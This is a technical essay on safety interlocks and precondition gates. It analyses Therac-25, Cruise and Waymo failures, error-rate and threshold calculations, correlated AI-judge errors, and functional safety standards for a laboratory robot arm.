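The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and each needed different equipment in the beam's path. MIT's *Turntable Positioning* describes a rotating table that carried this equipment. The table had one position for electrons, one for X-rays and a third, the field-light position, for lining up the patient without a beam. Three microswitches monitored the table. The machine could fire safely only if the table was in the right position for the selected beam.

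After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports that the only cause AECL's engineers could think of was a temporary failure of the microswitches. They redesigned the circuit so that the computer could detect the failure of any one switch. AECL estimated that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but all the later accidents happened with the new circuit in place.

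At least two of the faults behind those accidents were in the software, and lecture slides from the University of Texas describe how each one worked. The first occurred when an operator corrected the treatment settings while the machine was adjusting its magnets. The program checked for such changes while it waited for the first magnet, but then cleared the flag that kept it checking. A later correction appeared on the screen without changing all of the machine's settings, so the operator could start the wrong treatment while the screen showed the right one.

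The second fault was in the position check. The program checked the equipment in the beam path unless a one-byte variable was zero, which meant that no check was needed. The setup routine added one to the variable each time it ran. One byte can hold only the values 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment with the table in the field-light position, the machine could fire a 25-million-electron-volt beam with none of the treatment equipment in its way.

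If presses fall at random, each has a one in 256 chance of hitting the gap. A tester who put the table in the wrong position and pressed the button 100 times would have a 68% chance of never seeing the fault. AECL repaired the fault by assigning the variable a fixed non-zero value each time instead of adding one. It also had to add hardware protection that did not depend on the program.

The program never used the microswitch readings on the pass that mattered, so better microswitches could not have fixed this. The fault was harmful because the rest of the program treated a skipped check the same as a passed one. A three-valued state that started as "undecided" would have distinguished the two. The Therac-25 history is less complete than that of the aircraft accidents. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information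 exists about how AECL developed and managed the software.

### Misclassification: the Cruise collision of 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

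The software used the type of collision to decide whether to stay where it was or move out of traffic. In its recall filing, Cruise told regulators that the collision detection software had classified the crash as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. Moving was safe only if nobody lay under the car or in front of it, and the software used the collision type as a proxy for that condition.

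An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them. The system therefore had no record of a person that would count against moving, just as the laboratory arm could move if no hands were recorded.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash like this one. Engineers had designed the cars to pull over because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. As at Warsaw, no single default was safe in every situation, so the gate had to identify the situation correctly.

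### Misclassification, and a wrong human answer: Waymo and school buses

In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off. Other drivers must generally stop and stay stopped. The end of these signals is the precondition for a waiting driverless car to move off.

The vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo's driverless taxis in October 2025 after a video of one in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus, crossed in front of it close to children getting off, then turned left around the bus and drove on. TechCrunch's *Waymo probed by National Transportation Safety Board over illegal school bus behavior* reported Waymo's explanation that neither the stop sign nor the flashing lights were visible from the car's position.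 If so, the system treated undetected signals as if they were off.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, the company gave a different cause for a larger group of incidents. In these, its cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then moved off while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo's software includes features meant to keep a car from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. Those features had not caused this problem until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the system sometimes classified the waiting car as being in the bus's way, so the car drove on to clear the road.

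By this account, a car could detect the bus and its signals correctly and still pass it. The software wrongly accepted a second predicate, roughly impeding(bus), and ranked it above the reason for staying still. The rule itself had not changed, but a change to the upstream prediction model made its condition true in the wrong situations. The same can happen to any gate that takes its inputs from a model that others update for their own purposes.

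The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. All the vehicles had new software by 17 November 2025. The software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for an active school bus.

Education Week (2026) reported that the violations continued after the update and that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 in total by late January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of them. On the morning of 12 January, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. Its system then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and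 the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

Here the system checked the right predicate, but a person supplied the wrong truth value. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo says that its remote staff advise the cars without steering or driving them and that about 70 are on duty at any time. But advice that changes a precondition from false to true has the same effect as a command to go. If the software had required the agent's answer to agree with the car's own reading, a single wrong "No" could not have released the car while its cameras showed active signals. That rule would cause more false blocks, though, and the car consults a person mainly because its own reading is in doubt.

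Neither agency has finished its investigation. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the January incident and has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote staff play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus. In November 2026 it opened a recall query, which is a stage of investigation, into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software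 Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

### Sorting the failures

The table classifies each case by the mechanism that best explains the wrong truth value. The entries for Mars Polar Lander and the Atlanta car are based on probable or reported causes.

| Case | Condition the logic needed | What it used | Main mechanism | Error |
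|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Aircraft on the ground | Load or wheel speed at both main legs | Proxy | False block |
| Three Mile Island | Relief valve closed | Power to the solenoid | Command mistaken for state | False accept |
| Mars Polar Lander | Lander on the surface | A stored leg signal | Stored transient | False accept |
| 737 MAX | Angle of attack too high | One vane | Single source | False accept |
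| Therac-25, 1987 | Turntable in position | A variable that had rolled over | Software fault | False accept |
| Cruise | Nobody under or ahead of the car | Type of collision | Misclassification | False accept |
| Waymo, Atlanta | Bus signals off | No signals detected | Missing data read as "off" | False accept |
| Waymo, recall | Car impeding the bus | Predicted intentions | Misclassification | False accept |
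| Waymo, 12 January | Bus signals off | A remote agent's answer | Human misjudgement | False accept |

Most of the cases could go in more than one row of the table. The pressuriser level at Three Mile Island was a proxy, and so was the collision type at Cruise. The Waymo car in January depended on a single source once the agent had replied. Identifying the main mechanism is still useful because it shows what to fix. A second load sensor on each of the A320's legs would not have helped, because it would have agreed with the first. A better vane on one side of a 737 would still have left the system dependent on a single vane.

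The laboratory arm could fail in the same ways. If the gate doesn't clear a "rotor stopped" result from before a run, the arm can act on it while the rotor is turning. A technician watching a camera feed from another room can answer "yes, the slot is empty" about the wrong slot.

Investigators can't always separate the mechanisms. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on an earlier Waymo recall over collisions with chains and gates, attributes the crashes to how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. The first fault needs a repair in the evaluator, the second in the decision logic. These faults are harder to tell apart in learned components than in a lamp and a solenoid, because there may be no stored truth value that an investigator can compare with the actual conditions.

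### Rates and prevented accidents

Eight of the nine rows in the table are false accepts, but that ratio is weak evidence of how often gates make each kind of error. Investigators look into events that cause harm or alarm, and most false blocks end with a restart that nobody writes down. The false block at Warsaw was recorded because the blocked action was needed within seconds.

Case reports also lack a denominator. For Waymo, the natural one is the number of times its cars have met a stopped school bus. Twenty-five violations would be a 1% failure rate over 2,500 such encounters, but 0.01% over 250,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle, but that number isn't public, and the agency has kept the total count of incidents confidential. Mileage is a poor substitute. The fleet had driven about 100 million miles when the investigation began, according to NHTSA's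 *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, but most of those miles involved no school bus. Education Week cites an estimate that human drivers break school-bus laws 42 million times a year, but that doesn't settle much, because human drivers also meet far more buses.

Accidents that an interlock prevented are even harder to count, because there is no accident to investigate. The Therac-20, for example, was an earlier machine whose software had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but it also had independent protective circuits. When students at a teaching hospital in Chicago entered settings in unusual orders, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, which the staff considered a nuisance. Only after the Therac-25 overdoses became known did a physicist there trace the blown fuses to the same fault and recognise that the hardware had been stopping the beam.

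## How often will a gate be wrong, and how sure must it be?

An engineer can calculate how often a gate will be wrong from the error rates of its evaluators, a figure that accident reports rarely include. Suppose each of the four evaluators on the centrifuge has a 1% false-accept rate and a 2% false-block rate. The evaluator for rotor_stopped then returns "true" in 1% of checks when the rotor is turning and "false" in 2% of checks when it is still.

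### Combining four conditions

Suppose the rotor is turning and the other three conditions hold. The gate wrongly allows the load if the rotor's evaluator makes a false accept and none of the other three makes a false block. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

0.01 × 0.98³ ≈ 0.0094

or 0.94%. When all four conditions hold, a single mistake by any evaluator is enough to block the load, and the chance is

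1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078

or 7.8%.

Going from four conditions to ten raises the share of safe loads that the gate blocks to 18%, because each added evaluator can mistakenly return "false". It lowers the chance of loading into a turning rotor only to 0.83%, and that small drop comes from evaluators that block by accident. A new condition is worth adding if it covers a danger that the others miss, such as a tube without a cap.

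The extra false blocks also tempt engineers to loosen the thresholds. Suppose each evaluator compares a measurement with a threshold, and the measurement has the same Gaussian noise whether the condition is true or false. To keep the gate's false-block rate at 7.8% with ten conditions, each evaluator's false-block rate must fall from 2% to 0.8%. Loosening the thresholds that far raises each evaluator's false-accept rate from 1% to 2.4%, which more than doubles the chance of loading into a turning rotor.

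### The decision threshold

How strict a threshold should be depends on what each mistake costs. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, give a formula for this that dates from 1954, when Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived it for detecting electronic signals. For a gate, the derivation is short. Let p be the probability that the condition holds, given the readings so far. Let H be the cost of acting on a false condition and D the cost of blocking a true one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of allowing the action is (1 − p)H, and the expected cost of blocking it is pD. Allowing is cheaper when (1 − p)H < pD, which rearranges to

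p > H / (H + D)

Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that only the ratio of H to D matters for decisions of this kind. The laboratory therefore has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one load under a false condition, but it doesn't have to put a price on an injury. H is an average over all such loads, including those that do no damage. If one in 100 injures someone and the rest do no harm, setting H at 9,999 and D at 1 treats one injury as equal to about a million needless stops.

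With those costs, the threshold is 0.9999, so the gate should often block the action even when the condition very probably holds. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Suppose the rotor has stopped in 95% of the cases where the planner proposes a load, which is odds of 19 to 1. A "true" reading is 98 times as likely from a stopped rotor (98%) as from a turning one (1%), so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 98. The odds are then 1,862 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9995. The remaining risk, 1 in 1,863, is still above the permitted 1 in 10,000. A second independent "true" reading multiplies the odds by 98 again, to about 182,000 to 1, which brings the risk well below the limit.

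After the first reading, the best choice is to take another. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same three choices for doctors, with one threshold between withholding treatment and testing further, and a higher one between testing and treating. For the gate, blocking after one "true" reading has an expected loss of about 1. Taking a second reading and acting on it has an expected loss of 0.07, so a second reading is worthwhile unless the delay is almost as bad as a false block. But if p is below about 0.990, one more "true" can't raise it past 0.9999, and the gate would need at least two more.

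Different conditions can have different thresholds. If the samples are harmless, the laboratory might set H for slot_empty at 99. The threshold is then 0.99, and a single reading is enough.

### When two readings share an error

The second reading is this valuable only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Reliability engineers often describe shared failures with the beta-factor model. As Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, explain, it splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part due to a common cause, βλ. The model describes equipment failures, but it also works for wrong readings if a share β of each sensor's errors affects both sensors at once. With the rotor turning, the chance that both sensors return "true" is then

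β × 0.01 + [(1 − β) × 0.01]²

For independent sensors this is 0.0001. With β at 15% it is almost 0.0016, about 16 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part. The table assumes that the sensors share false blocks in the same proportion.

| Shared errors (β) | Chance that the rotor is turning after two "true" readings | Decision at a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 182,000 | Allow |
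| 6% | 1 in 26,500 | Allow |
| 15% | 1 in 11,600 | Allow |
| 20% | 1 in 8,900 | Block |
| 100% | 1 in 1,860 | Block |

Two readings stop being enough when β reaches about 18%, and real equipment comes close to that. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest a β of 15% for process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, up from 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. Across all their equipment groups, the new values range from 11% to 20%, up from 5% to 7%. A general figure may be badly wrong for a particular site, because some installations had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups, while others had an excessive share.

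Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't solve this. With β at 20%, the shared errors affect every sensor, and the chance that the rotor is turning stays above 1 in 9,500 however many agree. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more because fewer faults affect both kinds. For example, if a rotor comes loose from its shaft, every sensor on the shaft may be wrong, but a camera pointed at the rotor can still show it turning.

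The bottom row of the table covers a gate that sends the same photograph to the same deterministic model twice, so the second answer adds no information. Asking several AI models is better, but it helps less than asking the same number of independent models would. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the usual formula, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to about 3.5. Errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies.

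A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined eight AI judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of a single call, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the same change cut that share by a quarter. Voting therefore has to be tested on each task, using cases with known answers, to see whether it helps.

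### Retries

After a block, many planners simply propose the action again. If the rotor keeps turning and the errors are independent, the chance that its evaluator makes at least one false accept in 20 tries is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

A 1% error rate per check has become 18% per attempted load.

Independent errors are the worst case when the planner tries repeatedly. Suppose glare on the rotor causes all the errors, and that it is present in one situation out of ten and makes 10% of checks wrong when it is. The average false-accept rate is still 1%, but 20 tries now give at least one false accept in 8.8% of situations. If instead one situation in 100 always produces a wrong answer and the others never do, the figure stays at 1% however often the planner tries. Persistent errors therefore make repeated readings less useful, but they also limit how much repeated proposals raise the chance of a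 false accept. However, in the situation that always produces a wrong answer, the gate allows the dangerous action on the first try and will do so every time that situation recurs.

A planner that changes its proposal between tries can also run into such a situation. Suppose the rotor is full, and the evaluator for slot_empty always mistakes a black tube for an empty slot. A planner that proposes one slot after another will eventually reach the slot with the black tube, and the gate will approve the proposal. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this kind of search from repeated checks of a single proposal. Repeated independent checks can make a verdict more reliable if a majority of them must pass, but a search needs only one pass.

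Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on computer programs. Language models wrote programs until one passed a set of basic tests, and a more thorough set then checked whether it was correct. A correct program earned one point, and a faulty one that had passed the basic tests lost up to eight. The best number of tries was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computing time. When the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the reward for a correct one, the best number was sometimes zero. One reason is that problems that take many tries tend to be harder, and a program that passes the basic tests on a harder problem is more likely to be faulty.

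Repeated blocks are evidence that something is wrong at the centrifuge. If all four conditions hold and the errors are independent, the gate blocks three times in a row only about once in 2,100 loads. If the rotor is turning, the gate blocks three times in a row 97% of the time. Someone who was 95% sure that all four conditions held should be less than 1% sure after three blocks. A limit of three tries therefore stops very few safe loads, and it cuts the 18% to 3%. After the third block, the system should call a technician.

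The limit has to apply to the condition, not the wording of the proposal, or the planner could restart the count by asking for a different slot. The gate should also keep its earlier readings. If 19 checks show the rotor turning and the twentieth shows it stopped, a Bayes filter still gives a very low probability of "stopped", unless enough time has passed for the rotor to slow down. A gate that starts afresh with each proposal discards the first 19 readings and acts only on the last one.

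### How often the planner proposes something unsafe

An evaluator's false-accept rate covers only cases where the condition is false, so the number of dangerous loads also depends on how many unsafe proposals reach the gate. The next table uses the four-condition gate and assumes each unsafe proposal has exactly one false condition.

| Unsafe proposals | Unsafe loads allowed per 10,000 proposals | Share of blocks that are false |
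|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 89% |
| 10% | 9.4 | 41% |
| 50% | 47 | 7% |

The gate is the same in every row, but a careless planner gets 50 times as many unsafe loads past it as a careful one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a general formula for a verifier that never rejects a correct proposal. If a share α of proposals is correct and the verifier accepts a share ε of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong is

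(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

This rises as α falls, so a worse planner makes each "allow" less trustworthy.

The formula treats ε as fixed, but ε can change with the planner. Iyengar compared 17 language models whose programs were checked with the same basic tests. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. Laboratories should therefore measure a gate's error rates again whenever they replace the planner. This applies even to a plain rotor sensor, because a new planner may propose loading earlier, while the rotor is coasting at the low speeds where the 0.3-second rule fails.

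A trained classifier's probabilities also depend on the base rate in its training data. Suppose the rotor had stopped in 95% of the training cases, and the classifier now outputs 0.99995, which is above the threshold. If the rotor has stopped in only half of a new planner's proposals, the prior odds are 1 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. Elkan's formula for a changed base rate, which assumes that nothing else about the cases has changed, then gives a correct probability of about 0.9991. This is below the threshold, so the gate should block. Swets and colleagues describe a similar oversight with HIV tests. Manufacturers chose the thresholds for screening donated blood, then left them unchanged when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. The infection rate in the groups tested ranged from about 30 to 45,000 per 100,000.

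With a careful planner, as in the first row of the table, nearly nine blocks in ten are false. False alarms often outnumber real detections when the danger is rare. Swets and colleagues cite a proposed luggage scanner that would detect 95% of plastic explosives and give a false alarm on 5% of other bags. So few bags contain explosives that the scanner was estimated to give 5 million false alarms for each real detection. They also report that officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one cockpit warning in 20 was true. Needless stops tempt people to bypass an interlock, so the cost D of a false block includes some of the danger the gate is meant to prevent, and D grows as false blocks become more common.

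### How many trials support an error rate

All these calculations need measured error rates. If an evaluator has a true false-accept rate of r, the chance that it makes no false accepts in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives roughly 3/n. By this "rule of three", an engineer who sees no false accepts in n trials can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a false accept, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. At one trial a minute, the arm would need three weeks of continuous work to complete 30,000 trials. A single false accept raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the 1% claim would then need about 470 trials in total.

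Only trials in which the condition is false count towards a false-accept rate. If a laboratory has recorded 10,000 ordinary loads without an accident, but the rotor was turning at the time of the check in only 100 of them, the record only supports a claim that the rate is below 3%. The trials also have to differ in ways that could affect the check, so 300 photographs of one closed lid under the same lamp count as little more than one trial.

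The measured error rate also depends on which false cases are tested. The hinge sensor makes far more false accepts when the lid is nearly open than when it is nearly shut. A tester who only tries a fully shut lid would probably never see an error. Testing the difficult positions separately and reporting a rate for each is more informative.

Running 300 clean trials of each sensor in a pair supports a rate of 1% per sensor. Multiplying those rates to get 0.01% for the pair is justified only if the sensors' errors are independent. Testing the sensors together avoids that assumption. With the costs and prior used above, the pair needs a joint false-accept rate below about 0.18%. Demonstrating that takes about 1,600 trials with the rotor turning in which the two sensors never both return "true".

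Suppliers and research papers often report average accuracy instead, the share of all verdicts that are right. Swets and colleagues call maximising it "not a very useful goal", because it ignores the balance between the two kinds of error. If the rotor has stopped in 95% of cases, a wire that always signals "stopped" is 95% accurate. The evaluator with a 1% false-accept rate and a 2% false-block rate is 98% accurate. A third evaluator that never made a false block but accepted 20% of turning rotors would be 99% accurate, the highest of the three. But if a gate acted on a single reading, the third evaluator's mistakes would do as much harm as 100 needless stops per decision on average, compared with 5 for the second. Even the second is a poor choice on its own, since a gate that always blocked would cause only 0.95 needless stops per decision. Requiring two independent "true" readings from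 the second evaluator reduces the harm to the equivalent of 0.09 needless stops.

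## What do functional safety standards demand of the sensing behind an interlock?

Functional safety covers protection that depends on a control system working correctly. IEC 61508 is its general standard for electronic and programmable systems. Machine builders mostly use ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of a machine's controls. Under both standards, designers have to assume that sensors, wires and relays will break, and arrange for the machine to stop when they do.

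### Failing towards a stop

In a fail-safe design, the most likely faults produce the same signal as danger. A guard switch usually closes a circuit when the guard is shut, and the machine runs only while current flows. The current stops if someone opens the guard, or if a wire breaks, a plug falls out or the power fails. Better switches add direct opening, in which the moving guard pushes the contacts apart through rigid parts, even if the contacts have welded together.

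The safe way for a sensor to fail depends on the action it permits. The arm may load a tube only when the lid is open, so the arm's lid switch should close the circuit at the fully open position. A broken wire then looks like a shut lid. The centrifuge's motor may run only when the lid is shut, so a broken wire should look like an open lid. No single on/off signal can do both, so the lid needs two switches. The rotor sensor with one pulse per turn fails unsafely because a broken wire looks like a stopped rotor. A sensor with two opposite outputs, one of which is always on, avoids this because the controller can treat two dead outputs as a fault.

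The European Union's new law on machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), contains the same principle. If any component of an interlocked guard or a protective device is missing or fails, the moving parts must be prevented from starting or must stop. A machine must also not drop what it is holding. If cutting the power opened the arm's gripper, an emergency stop could drop a tube of infectious material, so the gripper needs something like a spring to keep it closed.

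Fail-safe wiring does little to guard against a learned evaluator's mistakes. An engineer can make the gate block the action when a camera's cable breaks, but a vision model that misses a gloved hand still sends "no hand" over an intact cable.

### Two channels and self-tests

Some parts can fail dangerously however carefully an engineer wires them. A relay's contacts, for example, can weld together and keep the motor powered. The usual remedy is a second channel with its own sensor, input and relay, so that either channel can stop the machine alone. The controller compares the two channels and prevents a restart if they disagree. *ISO 13849* describes five structures, called categories. Categories B, 1 and 2 have a single channel; B and 1 rely on sound parts, and 2 adds regular tests. Categories 3 and 4 are redundant. Category 3 keeps its protection after any single fault, and Category 4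 also keeps it after undetected faults build up.

Comparing two switches reveals a fault only when the signal ought to change. If the lid stays open for a week and one switch sticks at "open", both channels agree until someone shuts the lid. Self-tests find faults sooner. For instance, a light curtain with two outputs regularly switches each one off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly to stop the machine, and checks that the voltage on the wire drops. If the voltage stays up, the wire has probably shorted to a live one. The curtain then switches both outputs off, and the output that still works stops the machine.

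Keyence's *PL Parameters* defines the diagnostic coverage of such tests as the rate of detected dangerous failures divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% as low, 90% to 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high. Suppose a rotor sensor fails dangerously once in 30 years on average, or 3.8 times per million hours. With 90% coverage, 0.38 failures per million hours go undetected, and with 99% coverage, 0.038 do. Detected failures are harmless only if the machine stops soon enough after each detection. Diagnostic coverage also applies only to broken parts, so a camera with 99% coverage may still miss far more than 1% of hands.

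Engineers often connect the switches of several guards in series to save inputs, but this can reduce diagnostic coverage below what the designer expects. Suppose one of the two contacts on guard A sticks closed. When someone opens A, the channels disagree and the controller detects the fault. But if someone then opens guard B as well, both channels go off, as in a normal stop. Once both guards are shut, the controller may allow a restart with the fault still present. Engineers call this fault masking. The 2024 edition of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocking devices for guards, limits the coverage a designer may claim for such wiring.

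ISO 14119 also covers deliberate defeat, such as taping a spare magnet to a switch. Coded switches respond only to a matching actuator, often a radio tag. The standard grades coding as low for up to 9 possible codes, medium for 10 to 1,000, and high for more than 1,000. With high coding, a tag from the next machine usually won't work.

### Common causes and separate controllers

A second channel adds little protection if one cause can disable both. The beta-factor model estimates how often this happens, and machine builders must also show that they have taken measures against it. For Categories 2 to 4, *ISO 13849-1:2023* requires a score of at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist that covers separation, diversity, environment and competence. In the 2015 edition, using different technologies in the two channels was worth 20 points, so a pair of identical sensors could still pass. That is reasonable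 for switches that mostly wear out at different times, but two identical cameras feeding the same vision model would tend to miss the same gloved hand, and separating their cables would earn points without preventing this.

Ordinary robot software changes often and has far too much code to check to this standard. Engineers therefore put the safety functions in a separate safety controller, often with two processors that check each other's results. The planner can command the arm to move, but it can't change the safety controller's program or cancel its stop. If safety software and ordinary software share a computer, IEC 61508 requires all of it to meet the safety requirements unless the designer can show that the ordinary software cannot interfere with the safety software.

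On the centrifuge, the lid switches, the rotor sensor and a light curtain would connect directly to the safety controller, which could cut power to the arm's motors. The condition slot_empty is harder to verify because it probably comes from a vision program on the planner's computer. The safety controller can check that the message arrived intact and on time, but it cannot check whether the slot is empty. Even with a well-built controller, that condition is therefore no more dependable than the vision program.

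### Performance levels and integrity levels

Standards grade a safety function by how often it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves it unable to protect anyone. ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PL), from a to e, and IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL). IDEC and Pepperl+Fuchs, two makers of industrial safety equipment, publish the bands in their product literature. For functions that have to act more than once a year, they are:

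| Dangerous failures per million hours | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | a | none |
| 3 to 10 | b | SIL 1 |
| 1 to 3 | c | SIL 1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | d | SIL 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | e | SIL 3 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | none | SIL 4 |

One failure per million hours, the upper limit for PL d, is one in 114 years of continuous operation.

The level applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the part that removes the power, and the failure rates of the parts add up, as Schneider Electric explains. Suppose the light curtain contributes 0.04 failures per million hours, the controller 0.02 and the relays 0.05. Each part alone would be in the band for PL e, but the total of 0.11 only reaches PL d. Besides keeping the total low, the designer has to meet the requirements for structure, diagnostic coverage, common causes and software development. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*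 (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, contains example circuits for every level.

The performance level (PL) a safety function needs depends on how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, used to set a default of PL d with a Category 3 structure. The 2025 edition sets requirements for individual safety functions instead, so a function that limits the arm's speed need not have the same level as one that detects an open gate.

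### Failures per hour and errors per reading

A vision model's rate of wrong readings can't be compared directly with the PL d limit of 0.000001 an hour, because the two figures count different things. Suppose a model judges no_hand_in_reach once a minute and gets 0.72% of its readings wrong. It then produces 60 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.43 wrong readings an hour. That is about 430,000 times the PL d figure, but the ratio doesn't measure how far the model falls short of the standard.

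The hourly target covers breakdowns that disable the protection, typically until someone repairs the equipment. A wrong reading can come from equipment that is working properly, and may be gone in the next image. Some wrong readings only block a safe action. The number of wrong readings per hour also depends on how often the model runs. At one check a second, the same model would make 26 errors an hour, although its error rate per check would be no higher.

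It makes more sense to count dangerous outcomes. Suppose a hand is in reach at one check in 1,000, and the model misses 0.72% of those hands. The number of movements that the gate wrongly allows is then

60 × 0.001 × 0.0072 ≈ 0.00043 per hour

or about one every 2,300 hours. This is still 430 times the PL d limit. To get below the limit, the model could miss no more than one hand in 60,000. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 180,000 independent trials with a hand in reach, and no misses, to support that claim.

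Passing this test would not give a model a performance level. The camera and computer can also break down, and their failures have to be added. Design faults, such as a wrong threshold or the variable that rolled over in the Therac-25, produce the same error whenever the same conditions recur. Standards therefore try to prevent them through specifications, reviews and tests instead of assigning them a failure rate, as they do for parts that wear out. A model's tendency to miss black gloves is much closer to a design fault than to a worn-out relay.

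If the arm in this example runs around the clock, the hand is in reach about 500 times a year, so IEC 61508's hourly table applies. The standard's limits on the chance of failure per demand are for functions that have to act no more than once a year. Using those limits by mistake would make 0.72% look acceptable for SIL 2, whose band is 0.1% to 1%.

### Detecting people

A performance level indicates how rarely a sensor fails, but designing a gate also requires knowing what a working sensor can detect. IEC 61496 covers both for light curtains and laser scanners. It divides devices into types by how they handle faults. A Type 2 light curtain tests itself periodically, so it can fail to detect people between a fault and the next test, while a Type 4 curtain keeps protecting them after a single fault. To check detection, an inspector passes a rod as thick as the curtain's stated resolution,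 such as 30 millimetres, through the field, and the curtain has to react wherever the rod goes.

IEC TS 62998, a technical specification from 2019, covers sensors that have no product standard, such as new kinds of radar and 3D camera, and combinations of sensors. It requires manufacturers to establish what a sensor detects, how dependably, and within what limits of dust, sunlight and other conditions. For a vision model, the limits are the harder part to establish, because hands vary much more on camera than test rods do, and the relevant conditions include clothing, posture, and whatever the hand is holding.

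### Response time and distance

A sensor also has to detect people early enough. ISO 13855 gives the rule for how far it must stand from the danger. In its familiar form, the rule is

S = K × T + C

where S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total response time, from the moment the person enters the detection zone until the machine has stopped. C allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor reacts. The standard uses 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2 metres per second for a hand at close range.

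Suppose a light curtain takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. A curtain with 30-millimetre resolution adds about 0.13 metres for reach, so it should stand at least 0.77 metres from the arm. If an AI model that takes 20 seconds to return a result replaced the curtain, the person would cover 1.6 × 20.3 ≈ 32 metres before the arm stopped. The arm would therefore have to stop whenever anyone came within 32 metres of it, which in most buildings means whenever anyone was on the same floor.

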